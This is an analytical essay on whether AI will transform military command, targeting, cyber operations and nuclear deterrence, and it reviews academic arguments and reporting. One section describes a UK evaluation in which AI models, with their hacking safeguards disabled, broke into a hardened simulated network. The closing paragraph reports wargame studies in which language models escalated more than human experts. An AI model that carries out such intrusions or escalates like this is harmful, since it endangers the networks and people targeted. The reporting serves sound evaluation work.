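This last argument repeats the 2020 theory but drops the assumption that limited its scope. In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay assumed that recent advances were not progress toward AGI, and concluded that judgment would stay with people. In 2025 Lindsay used the fact that judgment stays with people as a reason to dismiss AGI. But a machine that exceeded people at every kind of thinking would also be better at weighing goals and values. The dispute is over whether anyone can build such a machine, and a diagram of how decisions work today can't resolve it.

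The other arguments are better, though none of them reduces the probability to nearly zero. Commercial interests are a good reason to distrust a company's forecast, but they matter much less for a result that an opponent of the company can check. Vague definitions make every forecast about AGI hard to test, including Lindsay's. He may well be right on his own definition, because a system that failed in just one area would not qualify, but that system could still do most of the work of a headquarters.

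The argument about caring is harder to assess. As Lindsay accepts, a chess program wins without caring about winning, so indifference alone doesn't limit performance. Perhaps some work needs a person with something to lose, who notices that an order has stopped making sense and asks about it. If so, models should be bad at noticing such orders, which testers can check.

Zweibelson disagrees with Lindsay about nearly everything, but he also has no category between narrow AI and AGI. He describes today's AI as tied to "specific and narrow applications" and AGI as a total break from it. General-purpose models fall between the two, so evidence about them cannot by itself settle his disagreement with Lindsay.

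### The case against an AI general

Hunter and Bowen (2023) make a stronger claim than Goldfarb and Lindsay. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, they argue that machine learning uses the wrong kind of logic for command, so no amount of data or computing power would be enough.

The relevant kinds of logic are induction and abduction. Induction generalises from many cases. For example, the enemy attacked on 27 of the last 30 occasions when it moved bridging equipment up to the river, and it has now done so again, so an attack is probably coming. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, starts from a few puzzling facts and looks for an explanation. For example, the bridging equipment has moved up, but the ammunition lorries have stayed behind and the enemy's radios are unusually busy. A feint would explain all three facts, even if the enemy has never tried one before.

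Hunter and Bowen argue that war requires abduction, machine learning relies on induction, and neither can substitute for the other. They conclude that AI will be of limited use in both tactical and strategic command.

Their abstract uses "machine learning" and "narrow AI" interchangeably. An endnote states that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research programme could lead to it, "according to a former insider", citing *The Myth of AI* by Erik Larson. The journal received the article on 3 November 2022, less than four weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and accepted a revised version the following July.

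Most of the confusion comes from treating "narrow AI" and "machine learning" as equivalent, because LLMs are a product of machine learning and are not narrow. Equating the two makes a limit on narrow systems look like a limit on anything that anyone could train. Hunter and Bowen later made their case on *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, an episode of the podcast Angry Planet about software that Palantir and Anduril are pitching as agents to help commanders in combat. The episode's list of topics includes "the narrow definition of AI". Another strategist, writing in Military Strategy Magazine, warns colleagues not to assume that narrow AI will keep improving, because its potential is sharply limited. That may be true of every narrow system, but it would be a poor guide to AI as a whole if most of the improvement comes from models that are not narrow.

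Hunter and Bowen also argue from the theory of computation, and call undecidability "the biggest hurdle we identify". A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case. They cite a 2019 proof by Alex Churchill and colleagues about the card game Magic: The Gathering. Players can arrange the cards so that the game imitates any computer program, and one player is certain to win only if that program eventually stops. No procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop, so none can find the best play in every possible game of Magic, which is less messy than war.

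However, the proof applies to every procedure, including any that a human general could write down and follow, and it rules out only a method that never fails. People play Magic well without such a method. An army would be satisfied with software that planned better than its present staff, and undecidability allows for that.

### Proofs and long tasks

The second step of the argument, that machine learning can only do induction, confuses how a network learns with what it can do once trained. Training is a kind of induction, since it adjusts the network until its output fits many examples. The trained network then performs a computation on each new input, and this computation can include comparing rival explanations. Evolution also worked by trial and error, and it produced brains capable of abduction.

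When a program crashes, a software agent may list several possible causes, run a test that distinguishes between them, and keep the one that explains all the symptoms. Someone who saw a human programmer do this would call it inference to the best explanation.

Measurements of long tasks show how far agents can now take such work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the same organisation, the non-profit evaluator METR, found that models are still improving rapidly on a set of tasks that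 now includes far longer ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, on METR's earlier chart, the length of task the leading models could complete doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. A 50% success rate would be far too low for most military purposes, but a model cannot complete half of a set of long coding tasks without finding and explaining unexpected faults.

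Mathematics is a harder test because nobody knew the answers in advance. Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been an open problem since the late 1970s. A day after the first of these proofs appeared, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*, calls one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The conjecture held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional shape with flat sides. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, accepted the disproof.

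A finished proof is pure deduction, but finding one usually requires guessing which intermediate claim or unfamiliar object might work before there is anything to deduce from it. Specialists had been trying for decades to find these proofs, so the models could not have copied them from their training data. These results are strong evidence against the claim that trained systems can only extend patterns they have already seen.

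Hunter and Bowen could reply that the models merely imitate abduction. But a correct explanation of the enemy's movements is just as useful to a commander if an imitation produced it, so this reply would not support their prediction that AI will be of little use. A more promising reply is that explaining an enemy's behavior differs from explaining a software crash. A programmer can reproduce the crash by running the program again, whereas an enemy hides evidence, plants false clues and changes plans on learning that someone is watching. This difficulty is real, but it comes from the poor quality of evidence in war, as in Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory, and more data or better reasoning could reduce it.

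The proofs are also not evidence that machines are ready to command. An article in War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, argues that the human brain is "made of meat" and that researchers should assume human intuition has no inherent advantage over AI, even in war. This is a sensible answer to anyone who thinks machine command is impossible in principle, but it does not show how close today's models are to being able to command.

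### Checking a proof and checking a plan

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Training methods help explain such a gap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where software can mark the answers. It is harder to apply where success is badly defined or takes a long time to confirm, according to MIT Technology Review, as reported by Newsroom America.

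Some of the evidence comes from CRUX, a project that Kapoor and colleagues use to test AI on long and messy tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a harder experiment, in which agents received the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

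Two papers are a small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. But METR's results are similar. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. The gap between these tasks and easily scored ones could be widening while performance on both rises, and a commander would care more about the level of performance than the gap.

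Developers can use a proof checker to decide which of a model's attempts to reinforce and to measure how good the model is. Readers can use it to rely on a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Nothing comparable exists for a campaign plan. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, similarly argues that reliability is a suitable standard for trusting a model that identifies enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle verify its answers and retrain it if they are wrong. The standard works less well for LLMs used in intelligence analysis and planning.

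Some military judgments can be checked, though. A computer can test whether a supply plan overloads a bridge or requires more lorries than the brigade owns. Commanders will know within a week whether a forecast that an enemy division is about to move was right. A strategy is harder to check because it is tried only once, and nobody sees what a different one would have achieved. If AI advances fastest where answers are easy to check, it should reach logistics first and strategy last. Goldfarb and Lindsay's table gives the same order for different reasons, so their ranking of tasks may remain correct even if their explanation for it does not.

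Armies could try to create a checker by having models play millions of simulated wars, but a model trained this way learns to beat the simulation, including by exploiting any mistakes its designers made. Hunter and Bowen cite a February 2023 game of Go in which a person defeated an AI, years after such programs had surpassed the best human players. An enemy with enough time would look for similar weaknesses.

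Experiments with staff officers at the US Army War College, reported in Military Strategy Magazine, found simpler weaknesses in LLMs, which could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember more text than they can take in at once. The article says only that these failings may make LLMs unsuitable for high-level planning in the near term. This is a better kind of claim than Hunter and Bowen's because a later test can overturn it. Connecting a model to a calculator and a map database might already have changed the result.

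The same difficulty affects human commanders. Armies promote generals who have never fought a major war, based on exercises, their careers and the opinions of other generals. A fair test would have the same reviewers judge plans by officers and plans by models without knowing who wrote them. Even if the models did equally well, there would be reason for caution, because copies of one model in every headquarters could all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas different generals tend to make different mistakes.

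### Who may set the goals

Lindsay's statement that AI cannot judge what is worth killing and dying for could be a claim about ability or about authority. If he means that a model would give foolish advice on the question, better models could prove him wrong. If he means that a machine isn't entitled to answer it, tests and proofs can't settle the matter, because they can only change our estimate of what AI is able to do.

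In a democracy, elected leaders choose a country's war aims because the law and the voters have given them that authority, and they keep it even when they are poor strategists. A brilliant foreign general has no right to choose the aims for them, and neither would a brilliant model. Skill would not make a model accountable either. A court can try a commander and voters can remove a president, but such penalties would not work on a model because it has no career or liberty to lose.

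Goldfarb and Lindsay write that each prediction "requires a human to decide on payoff structures", meaning what the outcomes are worth. This can be read as a description of software or as a principle about who ought to choose those values. The description is no longer true, since an agent can set the values itself if someone lets it, but the principle still holds.

But a principle about who should make decisions is not evidence of who will make them. A government can hand decisions over to AI by law, or its staff can do so gradually out of habit. An officer might have ten minutes to choose between three plans, all written by a model that has usually been right. The officer still makes the decision, but only from the model's options, and rejecting all three would take some courage. The better the model's record, the harder it is to overrule, so improvements in capability can change who decides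 in practice without changing who has the right to decide.

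## Battlefield performance used as evidence about AI in general

Another argument is more practical than the theories of command because it is based on the AI that armed forces already use, not on what AI can do in principle. Its conclusion is that AI is evolutionary, a better way of doing what armies already do, because current systems often fail in unfamiliar places and armies still fight much as they did before. Most of the evidence comes from software that finds objects in images. Some causes of the failures and the limited change affect only such software, but others, such as slow procurement, would also hold back a general-purpose model.

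### The four parts of a military revolution

Owen Daniels (2022), in *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”*, made a careful version of this argument while at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). His framework originated in the 1980s, when Soviet theorists feared that American sensors and precision weapons, working together, would cancel out their advantage in numbers. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, turned their idea into the general concept of a revolution in military affairs, a new combination of ways of fighting and organising forces, often driven by technology, that makes the old ways obsolete.

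Daniels looks for four things: technological change, the evolution of military systems (forces build the technology into their equipment), operational innovation (they find new ways of fighting with it) and organisational adaptation (they restructure to exploit it). The first two are not enough. The American and Japanese navies both had advanced aircraft carriers before the Second World War, and he attributes the American advantage to new ways of operating and organising them.

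By this standard, AI had made little progress by December 2022. The technology was improving quickly but unevenly, and was brittle outside its training environment and easy for an adversary to manipulate. Military AI programmes were young, and neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces because of AI. Daniels concluded that AI was unlikely to reshape military affairs in the near term, though it might bring evolutionary change over the next decade or so. In a longer paper, *The “AI RMA”*, he judged AI more likely to complete the older revolution in sensors and precision weapons than to start a new one.

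His forecast has held up well for targeting. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, says in a podcast interview that every American combatant command now has the Maven Smart System, and that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). This is roughly what he expected AI to provide, a much faster way of finding and striking things.

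The forecast applies less to AI outside targeting, as Daniels acknowledged. He warned that analysts who "offhandedly dismiss even seemingly militarily irrelevant applications of AI" risk giving an advantage to more creative adversaries. He also named cyberwarfare and nuclear deterrence as areas where AI might one day be transformative. Reducing the forecast to "AI is evolutionary" omits both its time limit and these exceptions.

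The security company Recorded Future, in *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), concludes that AI almost certainly improved Iran's cyber operations, propaganda, targeting and surveillance but did not fundamentally alter its doctrine. Both findings can be true, but doctrine usually changes slowly, so six months without a new one is weak evidence about what the technology can do.

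### What the 60% figure measured

Articles about AI and the Iran war repeatedly cite a figure from a 2024 Bloomberg report on the accuracy of Maven's computer vision. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises the findings. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, an army unit that used Maven in live-fire exercises. Maven's training images came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. An Air Force Times report, which credits the same Bloomberg story, adds that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

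The tests therefore measured how well the software identified what was in an image, not how many strikes hit the right target. Neither account gives the number of images, the kinds of object, or the time the analysts had. They also don't specify whether the 60% is recall, precision or some other measure, and these can differ greatly, as they did for the launcher detector.

The figure also covers only Maven's detectors. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the wider platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024. An analyst can correct a detector's wrong label before anyone acts on it.

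*Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, cites further evidence from the book that detectors are brittle. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan, where people stood out against dusty yellow ground, succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background was thick green jungle. Long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it examined.

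A targeting system's confidence scores can be wrong along with its labels. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Daniel Simpson, then a major general in Air Force intelligence, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, Air Force Times reports.

But a detector's accuracy can change. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms did not suit the country, the snow or the tanks, as Manson tells Bateman. The American team gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using pictures of the long column of tanks outside Kyiv. The software then began to find things, and *Point, click, destroy* reports that on one day that year it found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine. A result from 2024 is therefore a poor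 guide to how the same software will perform in 2026, particularly over different ground.

Accuracy also doesn't measure speed. The same review describes a planned drone strike in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team ran the video through Maven, it detected him in less than a second. This is one favourable example, but it shows why a commander might want a detector that makes more mistakes than the analyst, as long as the analyst keeps watching too.

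### How the figure reached the Iran war

Four articles about the war use the 60% figure in different ways: Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, the Air Force Times report, an article on The Slop (a self-described AI newsroom), and one on the website Developments Today.

| Article | What the 60% describes | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Brew | Objects correctly identified in military testing, "as of 2024" | The figure now supports a worry about Maven's accuracy in Iran |
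| Air Force Times | Objects that Maven "can correctly identify", from the 2024 Bloomberg report | The present tense suggests that the figure is current |
| The Slop | Maven's "overall accuracy", credited to Forbes | The date and the word "objects" are gone |
| Developments Today | Maven's "overall targeting accuracy in the Iran campaign" | A result from image tests has become a result from the war |

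Only one of the four articles clearly draws on another. Developments Today says it based its article on reporting by Defense News, whose Ukraine correspondent wrote the Air Force Times report. The two articles share most of their facts, so Developments Today's additions are easy to see.

In its largest addition, Developments Today explains the number as meaning that about two in five of Maven's targets contained errors serious enough to affect the strike, including civilian buildings mistaken for something else. With more than 1,000 targets on the first day, that would mean about 400 bad targets in 24 hours. The report in Air Force Times makes no such claim. The rewrite also says the human analysts worked on "the same target sets" as Maven, which implies that someone ran a comparison during the war.

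Both articles begin with the American missile that hit a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war, which makes the error easy to believe. But the strike shows why recognition and targeting need to be measured separately. According to preliminary findings described in Air Force Times, US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. It is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A detector could correctly label the building as a building, and the target would still be wrong. Recognition also sometimes fails without producing a wrong target, as when a detector mistakes a tractor for a tank and an analyst deletes the entry.

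Other writers exaggerate in the opposite direction. A table by TRENDS Research (2026), a think tank in Abu Dhabi, credits the American system in Iran with "95%+ targeting accuracy". Establishing either figure would require a list of the targets Maven proposed and reliable evidence of what stood at each place. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) finds it unclear even how US forces used Maven in Iran.

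### Drones in the last kilometre

In the war in Ukraine, the pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by watching video that the drone sends back by radio. Jamming can cut that link just before the drone reaches its target. Ukrainian teams have tried trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone. The cable can't be jammed but can be cut. They have also added software that takes over when the link fails.

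The simplest software of this kind follows an object that the pilot has already marked on the screen. It compares each new image with the last one to find where the object has moved, then steers towards it. It can do this without identifying the object as a tank. A more advanced version carries a library of permitted targets, as Horowitz explains to Schneider, and uses it to continue the attack if jamming breaks the link in the last kilometre.

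It is hard to say how much this helps. Horowitz gives no hit rates with and without the software. The closest figure comes from Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate, and it concerns finding targets more than steering towards them. The article presents the Pentagon's 60% figure as confirmation, although that figure came from a different system and task.

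Even a measured hit rate would need careful interpretation. Suppose that 60% of drones hit their targets when the link survives, and none do when it fails. Now suppose that software lets 40% of the drones that lose their link hit anyway. If jamming cuts off 50 drones out of 100, the software raises the number of hits from 30 to 50. If it cuts off only ten, the number rises from 54 to 58. The same program would look like a breakthrough where jamming is heavy and hardly worth its price where jamming is light. A fair comparison would test similar drones with and without the software, against similar targets and under similar jamming.

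Matviyuk says that his company's operators always give the final command to strike, to avoid killing civilians. He expects automatic targeting to work better in large offensives, when the enemy has less chance to hide its vehicles. Manson tells Bateman that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the autonomous drones the United States is developing. Maven's algorithms, adapted for drones and fed images of Chinese ships, could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

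Bradley Boyd took the fact that people still pilot the drones in Ukraine as evidence about fielded AI in general. The reasons given here for keeping human pilots are narrower. A small drone has one camera and little time, its target is under a net, and a mistake may kill a civilian. We can't infer from these constraints whether a model in a data centre can plan a supply route, or even how well image recognition can work elsewhere in the same war. With satellite images, for example, a false alarm may only waste an analyst's time.

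### Which causes carry over

Two of the causes of these failures are specific to detection, and one of them is the shortage of labelled images. According to *Point, click, destroy*, training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled pictures, and the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. A language model can summarise a new kind of supply report without such a collection.

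Camouflage works by changing what a sensor receives. An enemy can also deceive a language model, for example with forged messages, but a net over a tank has no effect on a model that is writing code. If someone asks a general-purpose model to examine images of the tank, the net can affect it too, and such models have their own weaknesses at vision.

The remaining causes come from how armed forces buy and use technology, so they apply to any AI. Manson told Bateman that the algorithms for drones never arrived on time, engineers struggled to fit them to many different aircraft, offices fought one another, and companies preferred their own algorithms to Maven's. A language model doesn't have to fit inside a drone, but somebody still has to sign a contract for it, approve it for secret networks and connect it to the right databases.

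Poor data sharing also affects both kinds of system. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when the Maven team wanted to build a submarine detector, it discovered that the navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. A general-purpose model would not need those recordings as training examples in the same way, but it would lack the same facts if an officer asked it where submarines had appeared over the past year.

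New ways of working are the hardest part of a military revolution to acquire. Daniels quotes Marshall's view that a revolution takes place only "when new concepts of operation develop", often together with new organisations. Suppose a model can revise an air campaign plan in ten minutes, but the headquarters approves plans once a day. The model will save the staff work, but the aircraft will fly no sooner. The headquarters would have to change its approval process to speed this up, since even a better model's plans would wait for the daily approval.

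The strongest part of the evolutionary argument is about speed. Probasco (2024) argues in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the experience of the 18th Airborne Corps shows armed forces can overcome such obstacles. In exercises, the corps ran a targeting cell of about 20 people that produced about as much as a cell of roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That looks like the organisational adaptation that Daniels could not find in 2022, at least in one unit. Tech Brew applies the figure of 20 to the Iran war, much as others did with the 60% figure. CSET has since suggested that decision-support software could bring similar improvements to ammunition resupply and air mission planning, neither of which involves recognising tanks.

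The obstacles also don't slow every system equally. A detector may need new images for each region and new engineering for each aircraft. Once a headquarters has approved access to a language model, the supplier can replace the model with a better one for all users at once, although the military would still have to test the replacement. Slow adoption of detectors is therefore relevant evidence about general-purpose models, but a forecast based on it would probably overestimate the delay.

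### When the target is a computer network

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* separates four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Nearly all the evidence about Maven and Ukrainian drones concerns hiding and finding. A December 2026 test shows how different the result can be in cyber operations.

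The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has separate sections for office work, administration and research. Its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and its computers have automated protection. The designers did not plant a way in. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a valid account. It had to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator in the research section, and was not told how to do so.

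Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that two general-purpose OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, including all 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. Five hours was not typical for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

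The causes of Maven's failures mostly do not apply to these models. They did not need thousands of labelled pictures of this network, and they could learn from each failed attempt because a computer either grants access or refuses it. A drone gets no such second attempt at a camouflaged tank. These models took over a network that was new to them, so the claim that "AI is too brittle for unfamiliar conditions" is not true of all AI.

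Zorz lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. No security staff, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the intrusion, though a good team might have noticed something over 15 hours. The designers had turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked recent security updates, and a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. The network was also smaller than most organisations' networks and had no real users or cloud services. But AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

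The absence of defenders is the biggest obstacle to drawing a military conclusion. An enemy headquarters would have people looking for intruders, and they might disconnect a computer as soon as it behaved strangely. The goal was also narrow, since stealing one administrator's password is only a first step towards, say, blinding an air-defence system as aircraft cross the border. That would require intelligence about the system, legal approval and a commander who had planned around it, so the institutional limits apply again.

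However, they slow armies down more than they protect defenders. A criminal group doesn't need a new doctrine or a Pentagon contract to steal a company's research. If it can obtain a model of this quality without safeguards, the computing may cost only a few hundred dollars.

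## Claims about advanced general AI applied to weapons and sensors

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that an AI far more capable than today's models would have sensors that find everything and weapons that always hit the right target. Such an AI would still depend on what the sensors pick up, what the factories have built and how the enemy responds. Others take a language model's moves in a written wargame as evidence about "military AI" in general, or treat the danger of losing control of a superhuman AI as a danger of drones.

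### From superintelligence to a disarming strike

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read forecast of this kind, *Situational Awareness*, in 2024. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail," he discusses superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human experts. His argument has four steps.

1. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night.
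2. They would get through decades of military research in a few years.
3. A lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology is decisive. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31.
4. A country that is one to three years ahead in superintelligence could therefore defeat any rival, even a nuclear power.

The last step is the hardest, because a nuclear power can normally retaliate after an attack. It hides some of its missiles on submarines or trucks, so an attacker can't be sure of destroying them all. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensor networks and analysis could locate mobile launchers and "even the quietest current nuclear submarines". He spends only one sentence on this shift from what AI can think to what sensors can detect. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, but he believes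 the advantage would be decisive even without "godlike advances".

The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks because the coalition had already built its stealth aircraft and guided bombs and trained people to use them. A design 20 years ahead must still be built before it can sink a submarine. During the same war, coalition aircraft searched the desert for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and the US Air Force's later survey of the air war found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any.

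*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, supplies some of the steps that Aschenbrenner skips. In one of its two endings, the United States and China build zones of automated factories that are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. A superintelligence called Agent-5 offers the US military weapons that include perhaps a few thousand undersea drones, which would find and follow enemy nuclear submarines and attack them all at once. The scenario includes the factories but doesn't explain how the drones would find the submarines.

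*Genesis* (2024), by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, similarly moves from claims about machine intelligence to claims about killing. Lindsay, who rejects AGI forecasts in general, quotes its prediction that machines will have "highly precise capabilities of killing humans with little degree of uncertainty". He calls this contradictory because another passage describes a world in which leaders cannot trust even their most solid intelligence. Both statements could be true if "precise" describes only where a missile lands, but a missile that hits its coordinates exactly can still kill the wrong people if those coordinates are out of date. Certainty about who is at the target has to come from military intelligence, which the book predicts leaders will stop trusting.

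### Listening for a submarine

Navies search for submarines mainly with passive sonar, which uses underwater microphones to listen without sending out sound. Detection depends on how much noise the submarine makes, how much of it is lost as it travels through the water, how loud the sea is, and how many microphones are near enough.

Suppose an array of microphones can detect a quiet submarine up to 5 kilometres away. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from the same submarine at 10 kilometres is a quarter as strong. If AI can pick out this weaker signal, each array covers 314 square kilometres instead of 79, and the number needed to watch a patrol area of a million square kilometres falls from about 12,700 to 3,200, ignoring overlaps. This is a large improvement, but the navy still has to build 3,200 arrays, put them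 in the right places, power them and get their data back to shore.

The submarine's designers could cancel the gain by cutting its noise to a quarter. A storm or heavy shipping could do the same by making the sea four times as loud. Seawater also bends and absorbs sound, depending on temperature and depth. According to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), warming is reducing the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied. No software can analyse sound that never reaches a microphone. A commentary from LawAI makes this point in reply to Aschenbrenner, although it accepts that AGI might improve sensors dramatically.

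Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined several technologies that might expose missile submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and only in an evolutionary way. He considers a threat to these submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. That forecast depends partly on how fast research proceeds, so it would be less reliable if AI compressed decades of research into a few years.

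Finding a mobile missile launcher is not enough to destroy it, because it can move before the attacker's missile arrives. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel almost 7 kilometres in the ten minutes that a missile might take to reach it, and could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. The attacker has to keep watching the launcher and be able to redirect the missile in flight. Even a perfect image recogniser would not help between satellite passes, when it has no new images, but a general-purpose model might help by working out which roads can bear the launcher's weight and where its crew usually hides. However, the defender can also use AI to choose hiding places and move decoys.

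In the March 2026 interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers accept that AI could help combine sensor data to track submarines, but expect physics and countermeasures to limit the benefit. They also explain that a partial improvement changes little, because an attacker who found nine submarines out of ten would still face the missiles on the tenth. The United States is about 15 times richer than Russia but still cannot impose its will, because Russia can threaten nuclear retaliation.

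### Could AI design better sensors?

The best reply to these objections is that they describe today's sensors, and a very capable AI could design new ones or make existing designs affordable. Pimpale (2026) develops this reply in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the defender can afford to keep up.

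Pimpale's plan for finding submarines combines three kinds of equipment. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine if it is within 200 metres of the surface and the weather is clear. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines that the satellites found. Sanchez does not think that satellites improve detection, so he and Pimpale disagree about the sensors themselves, regardless of how capable the AI analysing their data is. Trials at sea could test whether radar can distinguish the wake of a slow, deep submarine from ordinary waves.

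Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. His evidence includes the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and finance, legal work and other administration take another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% pays mainly for making and launching the rockets. Even if AI did all the research, development and administration for free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. To cut costs tenfold, the companies would also have to reduce the cost of making and launching rockets by two thirds to four fifths.

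His partial answer is that the price of bought-in parts also covers a lot of intellectual work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. But he attributes much of this price to low production volumes. A programme that needed thousands of star trackers would spread the research cost over all of them, whether people or AI had done the research. The savings from AI would therefore be smaller for the huge constellation his plan requires than for a few experimental satellites.

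Pimpale's timetable for software, however, may be too slow. In a longer version of the argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he writes that 2026 models complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time, and he expects models to handle tasks of several days in the early 2030s. If task length doubled every four months, as it did on METR's earlier chart, models would go from one hour to three working days in about a year and a half. Construction and testing would then be the slow steps. He accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run its experiments.

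He also identifies a weakness in the defender's position. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons, and most submarines are in port. A surprise attacker would have to find only a handful of hidden submarines and would not have to follow launchers along country roads. The defender can make the attack harder again by keeping more launchers and submarines on the move, which costs money but needs no advanced AI.

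Pimpale shows that the limits of current sensors needn't be permanent, but he estimates a country would need two to five years to prepare such a strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might be decisive, though he bases this on hacking, drone swarms and biological weapons rather than new sensors. Hacking is the most plausible of these for a short lead, because an attacker can copy software immediately, and general-purpose models have already broken into a well-protected simulated network. But hacking would reveal a submarine's position only if somebody had stored it on a computer the attacker could reach. LawAI adds that the weapons themselves are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly.

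### Language models in nuclear wargames

In wargame studies, researchers ask language models to play national leaders. Rivera and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues put models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, and the models were more aggressive than the experts. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are several generations old.

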